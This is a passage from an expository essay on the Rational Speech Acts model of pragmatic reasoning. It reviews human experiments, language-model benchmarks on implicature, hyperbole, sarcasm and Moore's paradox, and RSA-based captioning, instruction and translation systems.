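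The Bayes factor favoured the mixture over a population of 95% L1 listeners by more than 30 billion to one. The speakers were much closer to the standard model, and about 84% were S1. The data slightly favoured a population of 95% S1 speakers over an open-ended mixture, but did not favour a population of 99% S1 speakers over it. As in the study by Sikos and colleagues, RSA describes people's word choices better than their interpretations.

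Even the 14% may be too high. In the doctoral thesis *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, Mayn (2026) asked participants after the last trial how they had chosen and compared their explanations with their scores. With the pictures from Franke and Degen's study, people could use visual features of the display to reach the right answer without reasoning about the speaker. Displays of plain shapes and colours were less prone to this, so Mayn used them in the later experiments.

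Those experiments give some idea of what separates the types. In *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (Mayn and Demberg, 2026), people who were better at logical reasoning and at Theory of Mind, the ability to reason about what others think, did better in the game. Mayn's thesis reports no such effect for working memory. If people solved complex displays by keeping a speaker's imagined listener in mind while comparing the speaker's options, I would expect memory to matter, but a null result for one measure is weak evidence that they don't solve them this way.

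Listeners also adjust to the speaker. *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* compares children and adults as speakers. Mayn found that people may take the same ambiguous message literally or as an implicature, depending on how competent and cooperative they think the speaker is, and that they quickly revised their view of a speaker during an interaction.

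RSA can represent this adjustment. In the earlier example with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and with alpha at 4, a listener who hears "blue" and is sure that the speaker is S1 gives the blue square a probability of 0.89. If he thinks the speaker is equally likely to be S1 or a child who picks any true word at random, the probability falls to 0.64. If he is sure that she picks at random, it is 0.50, and the literal interpretation is the rational one. Mayn instead suggests that listeners may be less willing to spend effort on deeper reasoning when they doubt that the speaker put any in, which is closer to relevance theory. Both accounts predict more literal answers to less competent speakers, so we can't tell from the answers alone which is right.

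Although few people were found to be L1, some of the literal listeners may have been able to reason about an informative speaker but doubted that an anonymous stranger on the internet was one.

### Why some figures of speech take longer

Reaction times seem to offer a more direct view of what listeners do. Bambini, Ghio and colleagues (2013), in *Differentiating among pragmatic uses of words through timed sensicality judgments*, asked Italian speakers to decide quickly whether sentences made sense. The materials included three kinds of loose or figurative use, each with literal and nonsensical counterparts:

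| Kind of use | Example | Literal counterpart | Compared with literal sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | "Those dancers are butterflies" | "Those insects are butterflies" | Slower and less accurate, with the largest cost |
| Approximation | "Those tires are smooth" | "That marble is smooth" | Slower and less accurate, with a smaller cost |
| Metonymy (naming a thing by something connected with it) | "That student reads Camilleri" | "That reporter interviews Camilleri" | Almost the same |

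Bambini and colleagues had predicted the order of metaphor and approximation from relevance theory, in which a metaphor stretches a word's meaning further than an approximation does. In the metonymy case, a student can't literally read a novelist, but people needed hardly any extra effort to understand the sentence. This result counts against the view that listeners always try the literal meaning, reject it and start again. The metonymy may have been easy because it was familiar, since people routinely use an author's name to mean the author's books.

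These times neither confirm nor refute RSA, because it is a theory of what listeners compute and doesn't specify the steps. Even if the formulas were read as steps, they would predict no difference in time, because L1 applies the same formulas to the sentence about dancers as to the one about insects. To test RSA with these times, a researcher would have to add a hypothesis, for example that a sentence takes longer the more it changes the listener's beliefs. The sentences also came with almost no context. In the RSA models of metaphor, the listener uses the topic and the question to work out which features matter, so part of the delay for "Those dancers are butterflies" might come from having to guess what the speaker was talking about.

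A better way to connect RSA with processing is to model interpretation word by word. People start interpreting a sentence before it ends, but the standard model interprets only whole utterances. Scontras and colleagues describe versions that model reasoning about each word and its possible continuations. They also describe experiments in which next-word expectations derived from RSA-style models agreed with recordings of brain activity. Data on the timing of comprehension could contradict the predictions of such a model.

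Without such an addition, appealing to a computational level can make the theory hard to test. Sikos and colleagues suggest that people may use the literal baseline as a shortcut to approximate L1, which would be one way to reconcile their results with RSA. That may be right, but if every departure from L1 counts as a shortcut, no experiment on listeners could count against the theory. A defender has to specify in advance when people will take the shortcut.

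### What the recursion improves

Several researchers had conjectured that each further round of RSA reasoning improves communication. The proof by Zaslavsky and colleagues that it may not do so rests on the weighted sum that each round does improve, or at least never reduces:

$$G_\alpha = H_S(U \mid M) + \alpha \, E_S[V_L]$$

*M* is the meaning and *U* the utterance. V_L is the utility from the speaker's formula, and E_S[V_L] is its average. The first term, H_S(U | M), is the entropy of the speaker's choices, which measures how unpredictable her words are to someone who knows what she means. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret this entropy as saved effort. It competes with the average utility because choosing exactly the right word takes more effort than saying whatever comes out.

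Suppose there are two equally likely meanings and two words. Each word fits one meaning to degree 0.9 and the other to degree 0.1, costs are zero and alpha is 0.5. The literal listener is right 90% of the time if the speaker uses the better word. As the recursion continues, she uses it less often:

| Round | Chance of the better word | Average utility | Entropy | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 and L1 | 0.75 | −0.56 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
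| S2 and L2 | 0.63 | −0.66 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| S3 and L3 | 0.57 | −0.68 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

G rises in every round while communication gets worse, because the speaker gives up some utility to save effort. The listener's updates can't lower utility, since it is the only part of G they can improve. With alpha at 2, by contrast, S1 already chooses the better word with probability 0.99.

Utility cannot fall if words are strictly true or false and the speaker S1 already chooses among them as randomly as their meanings allow. Zaslavsky and colleagues suspect that earlier simulations did not show utility falling because they typically started near these conditions.

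This result removes one reason to expect people to reason deeply. If alpha is low, someone who stops after one round of reasoning may understand others better than someone who continues.

The proof also led Zaslavsky and colleagues to a rival model based on rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with compressing messages when some error is tolerable. The model measures the speaker's effort by how much her words reveal about the meaning, and minimises that quantity instead of maximising randomness. *Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision* (2021) calls the ordinary version least-effort RSA to distinguish the two. If the speaker can also say "friend", which fits every object, and alpha is 0.5, the ordinary RSA speaker ends up using all her words about equally often, which tells the listener little. The rate-distortion speaker says "friend" every time,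 which is a much simpler habit, though it tells him nothing.

On the reference-game data, ordinary RSA did best with one round of reasoning, reaching a correlation of 0.98. The rival model reached 0.97 with five rounds and alpha at 1.2. The same answers therefore fit both a listener who reasons once and one who reasons five times, even though the two models differ in what the speaker is trying to save. These fits are too close to show which model better describes human understanding.

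### The case for one mechanism

Defenders of RSA base their case on the range of language use it covers, rather than on any single correlation. Degen lists models of reference, implicature, vague adjectives, figures of speech, politeness, generalisations such as "robins lay eggs" and sentences with ambiguous scope. Linguists had usually explained these separately, but RSA explains them all through the same reasoning about the speaker, and the same model also predicts what speakers say. A rival model that matches one dataset with a simpler rule would still have to explain the others.

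Researchers often measure the background knowledge separately too, which limits the modeller's freedom to adjust it to fit the data. In their study of generalisations, Tessler and Goodman had participants list categories and rate how common a feature was in each, then used the ratings as the prior, much as Kao and colleagues did for prices. Measured priors can lead a model to wrong predictions, as they did in the experiment with the sinking marbles.

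I think the range of phenomena that RSA models fit is persuasive evidence that listeners are sensitive to the speaker's aims and alternatives. It is less persuasive as evidence for a single mechanism, because most of the phenomena required additions to the basic model, such as affect, an uncertain lexicon or doubts about whether the situation is normal. Degen describes RSA as both a theory under constant revision and a tool for stating competing hypotheses precisely. Its usefulness as a tool in many areas doesn't show that the mind uses it.

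The better evidence comes from predictions that a model of a simpler listener doesn't make. When Goodman and Stuhlmüller's speaker had looked at only some of the objects, listeners stopped inferring "not all" from "some", while a baseline that uses only literal meaning and the prior predicts no change. This kind of test would be stronger if it followed the same people across tasks. Franke and Degen left open whether a person who reasons as L1 in one pragmatic task does so in the next. If one mechanism is behind all these phenomena, the people who solve the complex displays should also draw the finer inferences in other tasks.

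## Do language models interpret nonliteral language as these models describe?

People's interpretations often fit RSA's predictions even though few individuals seem to go through its steps. The same could be true of language models, which learned from text by people who exaggerate, hint and joke. A model that has processed "it cost a million dollars" thousands of times may have learned what the phrase conveys without working out why anyone would say it. Interpreting nonliteral language as people do is therefore not enough to show that a language model reasons about the speaker.

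### Kettles, watches and laptops again

Tsvilodub and colleagues gave the price scenarios from the 2014 experiments to three models released in 2024: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are now far behind the best ones, so their scores are out of date. The design is still useful because it tests a model's background knowledge separately from its use of that knowledge.

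For each scenario, the model rated, from 0 to 1, how probable it was that the item had cost a particular price. The researchers collected ten ratings for each combination of stated and possible price, averaged them, and rescaled them so that the probabilities after each statement added up to 1. They also tried several ways of helping the models. These are the correlations with people's ratings:

| Source of the predictions | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
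|---|---|---|---|
| The model, asked directly | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| The model, after an example that follows RSA's steps | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| The model, after an example about the speaker's goals only | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| The model, after an example about normal prices only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| RSA's equations, with the model's priors and its ratings of what a speaker would say | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
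| RSA's equations, with the model's priors | Over 0.9 | Over 0.9 | Over 0.9 |

When asked directly, the models took prices too literally. Only Claude consistently gave more weight to exaggeration as the stated price rose. The models also reversed the pragmatic halo, reading round numbers more exactly than sharp ones. People had inferred extra annoyance from an exaggerated price, but GPT-4o mini mostly gave similar annoyance ratings whether or not the buyer exaggerated, and Claude rated exaggerating buyers as less annoyed.

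The language models' judgments about prices were similar to people's. Their ratings of how likely each price was correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93, and their ratings of how likely a buyer was to find it expensive correlated at 0.78 to 0.97. Because the models used the same rating scale sensibly for these questions, the scale was probably not the main obstacle. When the researchers put the ratings into Kao and colleagues' equations as priors, the equations predicted people's interpretations well. But the researchers had tuned the cost of sharp numbers and the scaling parameter to the human data, whereas the models' direct answers were not tuned. Part of the gap between 0.5 and 0.9 may therefore come from the tuning.

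The examples in the prompts help show what was missing. In each one, Anne says that her new toaster cost 1,000 dollars. The full version covers what she might want to convey, the fact that toasters don't cost that much, and the conclusion that she is probably upset about the price. The version about normal prices states only that a toaster usually costs around 50 dollars, so hers probably did too. This shorter version leaves out her aims, but it helped all three models more.

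The models did best with the example about normal prices, which reminded them to fall back on an ordinary price if the stated one was absurd. If they had mainly lacked an ability to reason about the speaker, the full example should have helped most. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the example about normal prices ends by rating the probability of a 50-dollar price at 0.75, which is the kind of answer the models then had to give, while the full example, as printed, ends by rating whether Anne found the toaster expensive. But the example about goals also ends with 0.75 for 50 dollars, and it helped much less.

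### Guessing a number from a clue

Larger and newer models have done much better on a broader task. *On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the party game Wavelength, in which the speaker sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites and gives a short clue, and the listener guesses the number from the clue. On a scale from "hot" at 0 to "cold" at 100, one clue for 70 was "early winter", and people's average guess was 76. Some clues are far from literal, such as "Einstein", which one person suggested for a point near the "deep thought" end of another scale.

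The researchers collected clues and guesses from 708 people for 100 such problems. The strongest models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, guessed almost as accurately as people. The guesses of the best model in each family typically had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses, even when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. The models' guesses varied less than people's, so they captured the typical interpretation better than the range.

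Qiu and colleagues then added RSA. They used the language model's own interpretation as L0, had the model generate other clues the speaker might have given, and calculated S1 and L1 from these. This did not significantly improve the accuracy of the guesses. One likely reason is that this L0 isn't literal. A model trained on human text has already learned how people use words, so its first guess already includes much of what RSA would add. The researchers also found that the models often compared alternative clues in their written reasoning without being told to.

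RSA helped much more when the models had to give clues. The model proposed 32 clues and weighted each by how likely a listener would be to recover the number from it. The table shows the average error of the guesses, so lower is better:

| Who produced the clue | When people guessed | When Qwen3 32B guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, directly | 15.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3 32B, after written reasoning | 14.2 | 12.3 |
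| Qwen3 32B, directly, with RSA | 11.9 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, after written reasoning, with RSA | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| People | 9.0 | 9.9 |

Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, interpreted the clues it chose with RSA more accurately than it interpreted people's clues. It chose them using itself as the imagined listener, which favored clues that would work on a copy of itself. Choosing clues this way also helped human listeners, but they still did better with people's clues.

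### Scores on indirect and figurative language

Benchmarks from 2026 mostly find larger gaps than the guessing game did. These are the best model scores on four tests, with the human scores for comparison:

| What the model has to recognise | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Implied meaning in short, invented dialogues | 0.81 (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 0.91 |
| Implied meaning in recorded telephone conversations | 0.60 (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.78 |
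| What an indirect question conveys, in difficult cases | 0.67 (o3) | 0.88 |
| The emotion behind sarcasm, politeness and similar remarks | About 0.25 | 0.54 |

The first two rows come from ImplicatureX, a test from *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026). The test also includes sentences such as "Some places nail them for tax", from which listeners infer that not all places do. Gemma 3 27B got every one of these right, as people did. But Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B also got every one right when they were asked only about the belief itself, without the sentence or its context. In RSA, the inference to "not all" comes from the speaker's choice of "some", so a correct answer given without seeing that choice is not evidence of pragmatic reasoning.

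ImplicatureX then tests whether the models can withdraw an implicature. If a speaker says "some" and then adds, "I think they all do that now", the listener should become less confident of "not all". In the telephone conversations, the best model both recognised the implicature and lowered its confidence afterwards in 40% of cases, compared with 72% for people.

GPT-5.4 kept its original interpretation after 96% of irrelevant follow-up remarks. After remarks that should have made it more or less confident, its confidence moved in the right direction only 32% of the time. The measure may account for part of this apparent failure to update. The researchers estimated each of GPT-5.4's probabilities from ten answers. If all ten already agree with the implied meaning, a supporting remark cannot raise the estimate, so the model fails the item even if it understood the remark.

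*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) kept a question fixed and changed the situation around it. When a timid guest asks a host sitting beside an open window, "Don't you feel cold?", people choose "Please close the window" as the implied meaning. OpenAI's o3 did best of 12 models. The 21-point gap between o3 and people overstates the typical difference, since the researchers picked the 400 difficult cases partly because models and people tended to disagree on them.

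Unlike their errors on kettle prices, the models' errors here often came from reading too much into a question. An older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with the groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Somebody could mean that, but nothing in the situation suggests it.

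The last row is about affect. Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026), in *CEI*, wrote 300 scenarios in which somebody says one thing and probably feels another, and asked seven models to choose the speaker's main emotion from eight. Random guessing would score 12.5%, so 25% is poor. But the three annotators also disagreed a great deal. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was between 0.06 and 0.25, depending on the type of remark. In one scenario, somebody whose sibling keeps skipping their turn to cook says, "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go". The annotators chose sadness, surprise and joy, and the answer key lists sadness, so a model that answered "joy" would be marked wrong even though it agreed with one of the annotators.

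Models also miss implications that people draw from ordinary conditionals. Strictly, "If you tidy your room, you can have ice cream" doesn't rule out ice cream for a child who leaves the room untidy, but most listeners would assume it does. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with people on conditionals in four languages. In all four, people inferred more than the strict logical meaning. Some models followed strict logic perfectly and ignored these added implications, while others kept to a single interpretation throughout.

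Models can also score similarly to people overall while judging individual sentences differently. In Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, people and models rated 240 sentences, including idioms, sarcasm and Gen Z slang, on 40 questions such as "Is this sarcastic?" Average ratings from GPT-4, a 2023 model, mostly correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.90. Agreement was generally lower on which sentences resembled one another, especially for idioms and slang, and larger versions of Google's Gemma model were no closer to people. The researchers conclude that similar outputs may come from different representations. However, they calculated resemblance from the ratings themselves, so the result shows that the judgments are structured differently but provides little evidence about what produced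 them.

### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

Testing how a model reaches its interpretations requires looking at its speaker as well as its listener. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assertion and Belief*, using a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it often rains without our knowing, but nobody could sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining implies that the speaker believes it.

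The basic RSA model can't explain what is wrong with the sentence, because its speaker only checks whether her words are true and informative. Zheng and colleagues therefore replaced truth in S1's formula with a norm, a rule about what a speaker may say in a given situation:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \frac{A(s,u)}{N(u)}$$

A(s, u) is 1 if the norm allows the speaker to say *u* in state *s*, and 0 otherwise. N(u) is the number of states in which *u* is literally true, so a more specific sentence gets more weight. If A recorded only whether *u* was true, this would be the basic speaker with equal priors, no costs and alpha at 1. The norm depends on what the speaker is doing. Someone reading aloud has to say what is on the page, whatever she believes. For assertions, the researchers considered one norm that allows only what the speaker believes and another that allows only what her evidence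 supports.

The table shows when each version lets a speaker called Robin say the sentence:

| Robin's situation | If she must say what is true | If she must assert what she believes | If she must assert what her evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining, and she has seen it and believes it | No | No | No |
| It is raining, but she has no evidence and no opinion | Yes | No | No |
| It is raining and she has seen it, but a strong feeling makes her believe it isn't | Yes | No | Yes |
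| It isn't raining, and she reads "It is raining" from her notes and adds her own comment | No | Yes | Yes |

According to the researchers' analysis, the sentence makes sense only in the last two situations, so the evidence norm gives the right answer in all four. A person standing on a glass walkway may know that engineers have found it safe and still not believe that it is. If she says "It is safe, but I don't believe it," she is reporting a real conflict.

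In the reading case, Robin may say either "It is raining", which is literally true in three of the four states, or the full sentence, which is true in two. The weights are 1/3 and 1/2, so she says the full sentence 60% of the time. It is slightly odd that she gets credit for informing a literal listener who will wrongly conclude that it is raining. This doesn't affect the tests, because they depend only on whether she could say a sentence in each state.

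Zheng and colleagues tested 12 models from 2026, of which eleven were open models of up to 36 billion parameters and one was Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Each ran once with written reasoning switched off and once with it on. As a group, the models judged that sentences of this kind made less sense than ordinary sentences but more sense than contradictions, as people had in earlier studies. Rewording the sentence made little difference. When Robin was reading part of it aloud instead of asserting it, the models with reasoning accepted it 53 percentage points more often, while acceptance of an ordinary sentence rose by only 6 points. The models' judgments therefore depended on what the speaker was doing, and the models hadn't just memorised a bad string of words.

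The researchers then tested the model separately as speaker and as listener. They had asked the models for possible reasons for Robin's remarks and sorted the answers into 12 states. As the speaker, the model read a state and rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences. As the listener, it read a sentence and rated how likely Robin was to be in each state. If the listener reasons about the speaker, it should consider only the states in which that speaker would say the sentence.

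Most of the models didn't do this consistently. In the walkway example, Haiku and the Qwen and Gemma models with at least 9 billion parameters generally had the speaker go by her beliefs, so in this situation she would say "It isn't safe" and never "It is safe, but I don't believe it". Yet when the same models were given the second sentence as listeners, they inferred that she was in this situation. With reasoning switched on, the models accepted as listeners between 27% and 58% of the states they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the model family. With reasoning off, they accepted between 2% and 34%.

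Unusual priors can't explain these cases, since L1 rules out any state in which S1 would never say the sentence. However, the speaker's probabilities were not exactly zero. Because models often give a small rating to things they consider impossible, the researchers treated anything clearly below a threshold as zero, and this threshold lay between 4% and 15% depending on the model. Suppose a speaker would say the sentence 3% of the time in the walkway state and 0.5% of the time in each of the other 11. A perfect Bayesian listener with equal priors would then give the walkway state a probability of 0.35, and the test would count this as a failure. In the published ratings for Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest Qwen model tested, the speaker's and the listener's figures for the sentence correlate at about 0.78 across the 12 states, so for that model at least, the two are strongly related. The threshold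 less easily explains why reasoning widened the mismatch in every model family.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they reach their answers in a different way from RSA. Zheng and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,741 of these texts into types. When the sentence came without any context, 70% of the texts showed the model rejecting it directly because of a known rule, such as Moore's paradox by name or the principle that sincere assertion implies belief. When the context made the sentence sensible, the models usually reinterpreted it, for example as a report of what the notes said. The models never reasoned in these texts from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert, which is the step that RSA describes.

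Other work has found similar mismatches. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) tested up to 14 models on the same items, both as judges of answers and as answerers. Many were much better at judging whether an answer was appropriate than at producing an appropriate one, and a correct judgment on an item did not reliably predict a correct answer to it. For example, a model may recognise that "There is no king of France" is a good reply to a question about the king's age, but still accept false assumptions when it answers such questions. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2026) found that 19 systems performed differently when picking the figurative translation of an idiom than when writing one. These gaps are weaker evidence against models reasoning about speakers than they seem, since people also understand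 many expressions that they couldn't produce.

### What would count as reasoning about a speaker?

*PragReST* (2026), a method for training language models in pragmatics, uses the term "counterfactual pragmatic reasoning" for comparing what a speaker said with what she would have said if she had meant something else, which is the reasoning RSA describes. A single correct interpretation can't show that a model reasons this way. A better test keeps the words the same and changes what the speaker knew or could have said instead. Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested people this way by varying how many letters Laura had opened. A model that only associates "some" with "not all" would give the same answer whether she had opened two letters or three.

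A model's written reasoning is the most direct evidence available of how it reached its answer, but it may not be accurate. Researchers can instead intervene inside the network. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied stories in which a character misses a change, such as an object being moved, and so has an outdated belief about it. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an older open model, and replaced the outputs of its attention heads, the components that move information between words, one at a time. One group of heads in the middle of the network detected that the character's belief no longer matched the world. A later group then looked up the old or the new location accordingly.

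The middle group did the same for an outdated photograph and for a copied variable in Python code, neither of which involves a mind. When the researchers added the signal from the photograph stories to the belief stories, it shifted the answers about as strongly as the belief stories' own signal did. Transfer to the photograph and code tasks was weaker, with 23% to 68% of the effect of each task's own signal.

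This finding shows that success on a task about beliefs can't establish that a model has a dedicated ability to reason about other people. The model may still track beliefs, since a general mechanism for noticing that a representation is out of date can do so. RSA, as a computational-level theory, doesn't require a special mechanism for minds either. A similar study of hyperbole could test whether a model represents the speaker's goal and whether changing that representation changes the model's interpretation.

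How a model reaches an interpretation matters to its users mainly because a rule that usually works can give the wrong interpretation when the speaker is unusual. In the walkway case, Claude Haiku cited the rule about assertion in all of its reasoning texts, and in about half of them it based its answer on that rule and rejected a remark that made sense in the circumstances.

A model that uses a shortcut can also infer the right price but miss the complaint. If it follows the prompt about normal toaster prices, it will rightly conclude that a kettle said to cost 10,000 dollars probably cost much less, but those prices give it no reason to conclude that the buyer is annoyed.

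## What happens when the model is built into a language system?

Engineers can write the reasoning about speakers and listeners into the program around a language model instead of leaving it to the model. RSA's formulas need a literal listener, a set of utterances and a cost for each utterance. Researchers wrote these by hand for the cookie and kettle examples, but nobody can do that for a system that has to describe any picture it receives. Most systems built on RSA therefore get them from trained neural networks.

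In *Learning in the Rational Speech Acts Model*, Monroe and Potts (2015) took an early step by training a speaker model to learn the meanings of words from people's descriptions of furniture and faces. The model also learns people's habits. In a small worked example, it mentions that the target is a person, although every candidate is one, because people did so in its training data. It chooses among lists of attributes such as "glasses" and "beard" rather than writing sentences.

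### Sample, score, select

*Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (Andreas and Klein, 2016) sets out the method that many later systems follow. Its system is given two cartoon scenes and has to describe one of them so that a person can tell which it is. In one example, the scene to be described shows an owl in a tree, and the other scene has no tree. "The owl is sitting in the tree" is therefore more helpful than "The owl is wearing a hat", though both are true of the scene.

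The system contains two networks, both trained on ordinary captions whose writers were not trying to tell two scenes apart. The literal speaker, S0, writes a caption for a scene without seeing the other one. The literal listener, L0, reads a caption and gives each of the two scenes a probability. The system then works in three steps:

1. S0 writes 100 captions for the target.
2. L0 reads each caption and estimates the probability that it describes the target.
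3. The system combines the two networks' probabilities into a score and outputs the caption with the highest one.

The score is:

$$P_{S_0}(u \mid s)^{\lambda} \times P_{L_0}(s \mid u)^{1-\lambda}$$

Here λ is the weight on sounding like an ordinary caption. Some invented probabilities for the owl show why it is needed:

| Caption | S0 writes it | L0 picks the target | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.02 | Score, λ = 0.5 |
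|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The owl is wearing a hat" | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | **0.14** |
| "The owl is sitting in the tree" | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 | **0.87** | 0.10 |
| "Tree the owl tree" | 0.000001 | 0.99 | **0.99** | 0.75 | 0.001 |

If only L0 counts, the system picks the garbled caption, because a trained network can respond strongly to strings that no person would write. If S0 counts too much, the system goes back to a caption that fits the scene but doesn't distinguish it. Andreas and Klein found both problems in practice and settled on a weight of 0.02 for S0, which gave captions that people rated as fluent as S0's own.

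The system is still an RSA speaker. Choosing the caption with the highest score is the same as choosing the one that maximizes ln P(s | u) − C(u), where the cost C(u) is λ/(1 − λ) times the caption's surprisal under S0, so unusual captions have a higher cost. Alpha is in effect infinite because the system always chooses the highest-scoring caption.

People who read the captions picked the right scene 81% of the time, compared with 64% for S0's captions and 69% for captions from an earlier method that trained a captioner to distinguish images. When the two scenes differed by a single object, the figures were 68%, 53% and 58%, respectively. Guessing would give 50%.

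### Directions and translations

Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, applied the recipe to sequences of actions, such as walking through a building or mixing the contents of beakers. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to carry out the directions. The table shows how often the workers ended up in the right state:

| Who wrote the directions | Hallways | Beakers | Moving figures | Tangram shapes |
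|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal speaker | 63% | 29% | 31% | 60% |
| Speaker with RSA | 75% | 75% | 69% | 88% |
| People | 73% | 83% | 78% | 66% |

In the tangram task, the RSA directions worked better than the human ones. In one example, the human writer and the literal speaker both said to put a shape back without saying where, while the RSA speaker named the place. Each figure is based on only 50 sequences, but the gains are large.

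Fried and colleagues also built a listener that chooses the action sequence S0 would be most likely to describe in the given words. When told to walk along the blue carpet and pass two objects, it stops before the sofa, because a speaker who meant the sofa would have said "go to the sofa". This listener gained less than the speaker did. Its accuracy rose by 0 to 11 percentage points, with the largest gains on long routes where an early mistake ruins the rest.

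Ten listener networks and ten speaker networks combined by RSA beat twenty listener networks whose predictions were pooled, so the advantage of RSA doesn't come merely from using more networks. The directions that people found easiest to follow were not always the most similar to human-written ones. In the beaker task, accuracy rose by 46 points while BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap with a human-written text, fell slightly.

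Cohn-Gordon and Goodman (2019), in *Lost in Machine Translation*, used the same idea to stop translation systems from merging different meanings. Two systems of the time translated both "I cut my finger" and "I cut my finger off" into French as "Je me suis coupé le doigt". In their model, the state is the original sentence, the utterance is its translation, and the listener is a second network that translates back. A translation scores well if the listener can recover the original from it, so "Je me suis coupé le doigt" scores badly as a translation of "I cut my finger off" because it could equally mean "I cut my finger".

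They tested this on 750 news sentences translated from English into German, then used Google Translate to turn the German back into English. The BLEU score of the recovered English rose from 43.35 to 47.34. The score of the German rose from 37.42 to 38.29, so the extra precision didn't make the translations worse. The improvement is modest, partly because alpha was 0.1 and the system considered only two candidates for each next word.

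### The sentences a system never considers

The speaker in RSA compares each utterance with everything else she could have said. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are about 10⁴³ strings of ten words, so no computer can add up their scores. A system can instead sample some captions and choose among them. Andreas and Klein tested how the number of samples affects how well people understand the chosen caption. People picked the right scene 66% of the time when the system sampled one caption, 75% with 10, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000.

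But the system can't select a useful caption that S0 never generates, and S0 has no information about which other images the caption has to exclude. *Pragmatically Informative Image Captioning with Character-Level Inference* (Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts, 2018) replaced the single choice among whole captions with a choice at each character. At each step, the speaker computes how each of about 30 characters would change the listener's beliefs about which image is being described.

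Suppose the target shows a red bus, the other image shows a bus of another colour, and the only captions are "bus" and "red bus". S0 is equally likely to start the target's caption with "b" or "r", but always starts the other image's caption with "b". The listener then gives the target a probability of 1/3 after "b" and 1 after "r". With alpha at 1, the pragmatic speaker starts with "r" three times in four, and with alpha at 5, the value used in the experiment, more than 99% of the time. The listener's new beliefs become the prior for the next letter. Once the listener is nearly certain of the target, further letters can barely raise that certainty, so the speaker finishes the caption as S0 would.

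In sets of ten similar images, RSA reasoning letter by letter raised the share of successful captions from 48.9% to 68.0%, as judged by a separately trained network rather than by people. In two thirds of the cases where the RSA caption succeeded and that of the literal captioner, S0, failed, the RSA caption was not among S0's 50 likeliest, so re-ranking those 50 would have missed it. Reasoning word by word helped less, raising accuracy from 57.6% to 60.6%. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues suggest that this is because letters offer more opportunities to be informative. The weakness of any step-by-step method is that it fixes the start of a sentence before working out the end.

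Another remedy is to do the reasoning during training, so that the finished network can speak without it. Andreas and Klein trained a network on captions from their full system. The network reached 69%, compared with 66% for the literal speaker and 83% for the full system. The gain may have been small because most of the training pairs were easy to tell apart, so the captions contained few examples of careful choice.

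White, Mu and Goodman (2020), in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, trained the speaker on RSA's objective instead of on its output. The speaker produces a description, and the training penalises it by this amount:

$$-\ln P_{L_0}(s \mid u) + C(u)$$

This is the negative of the utility in S1's formula, without the sum over alternatives. Because L0 is a network, the training procedure can calculate how each word affected the listener's answer and adjust the speaker accordingly. A speaker trained only on whether the listener guessed right did far worse, and in one of the two games it learned nothing.

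In a game where the speaker has to identify one of three colour patches for a listener, this speaker succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 67% for a speaker that ignored the other patches. Like people, it also used more words when the colours were similar. But its descriptions drifted away from normal English because the training rewarded only success with the listener. The same problem produced the owl's garbled caption, and this speaker had no S0 to limit it. White and colleagues hypothesise that people, too, may turn slow reasoning into habits of speech.

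### Proposers, evaluators and selectors

Large language models can now generate alternatives for almost any situation. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) divides a system that uses these models into three kinds of module. Proposers are language models that generate things the speaker could have said or meant. Evaluators are language models that assess these alternatives, for example by deciding whether a sentence is true of a state. Selectors are ordinary program code that combines the assessments into an answer. In the captioning recipe, S0 is the proposer, L0 is the evaluator, and the selector picks the highest score.

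They call the framework SAGE and tested it on three tasks. Each task follows another established account of pragmatic reasoning that needs alternatives as RSA does, but none uses RSA's equations.

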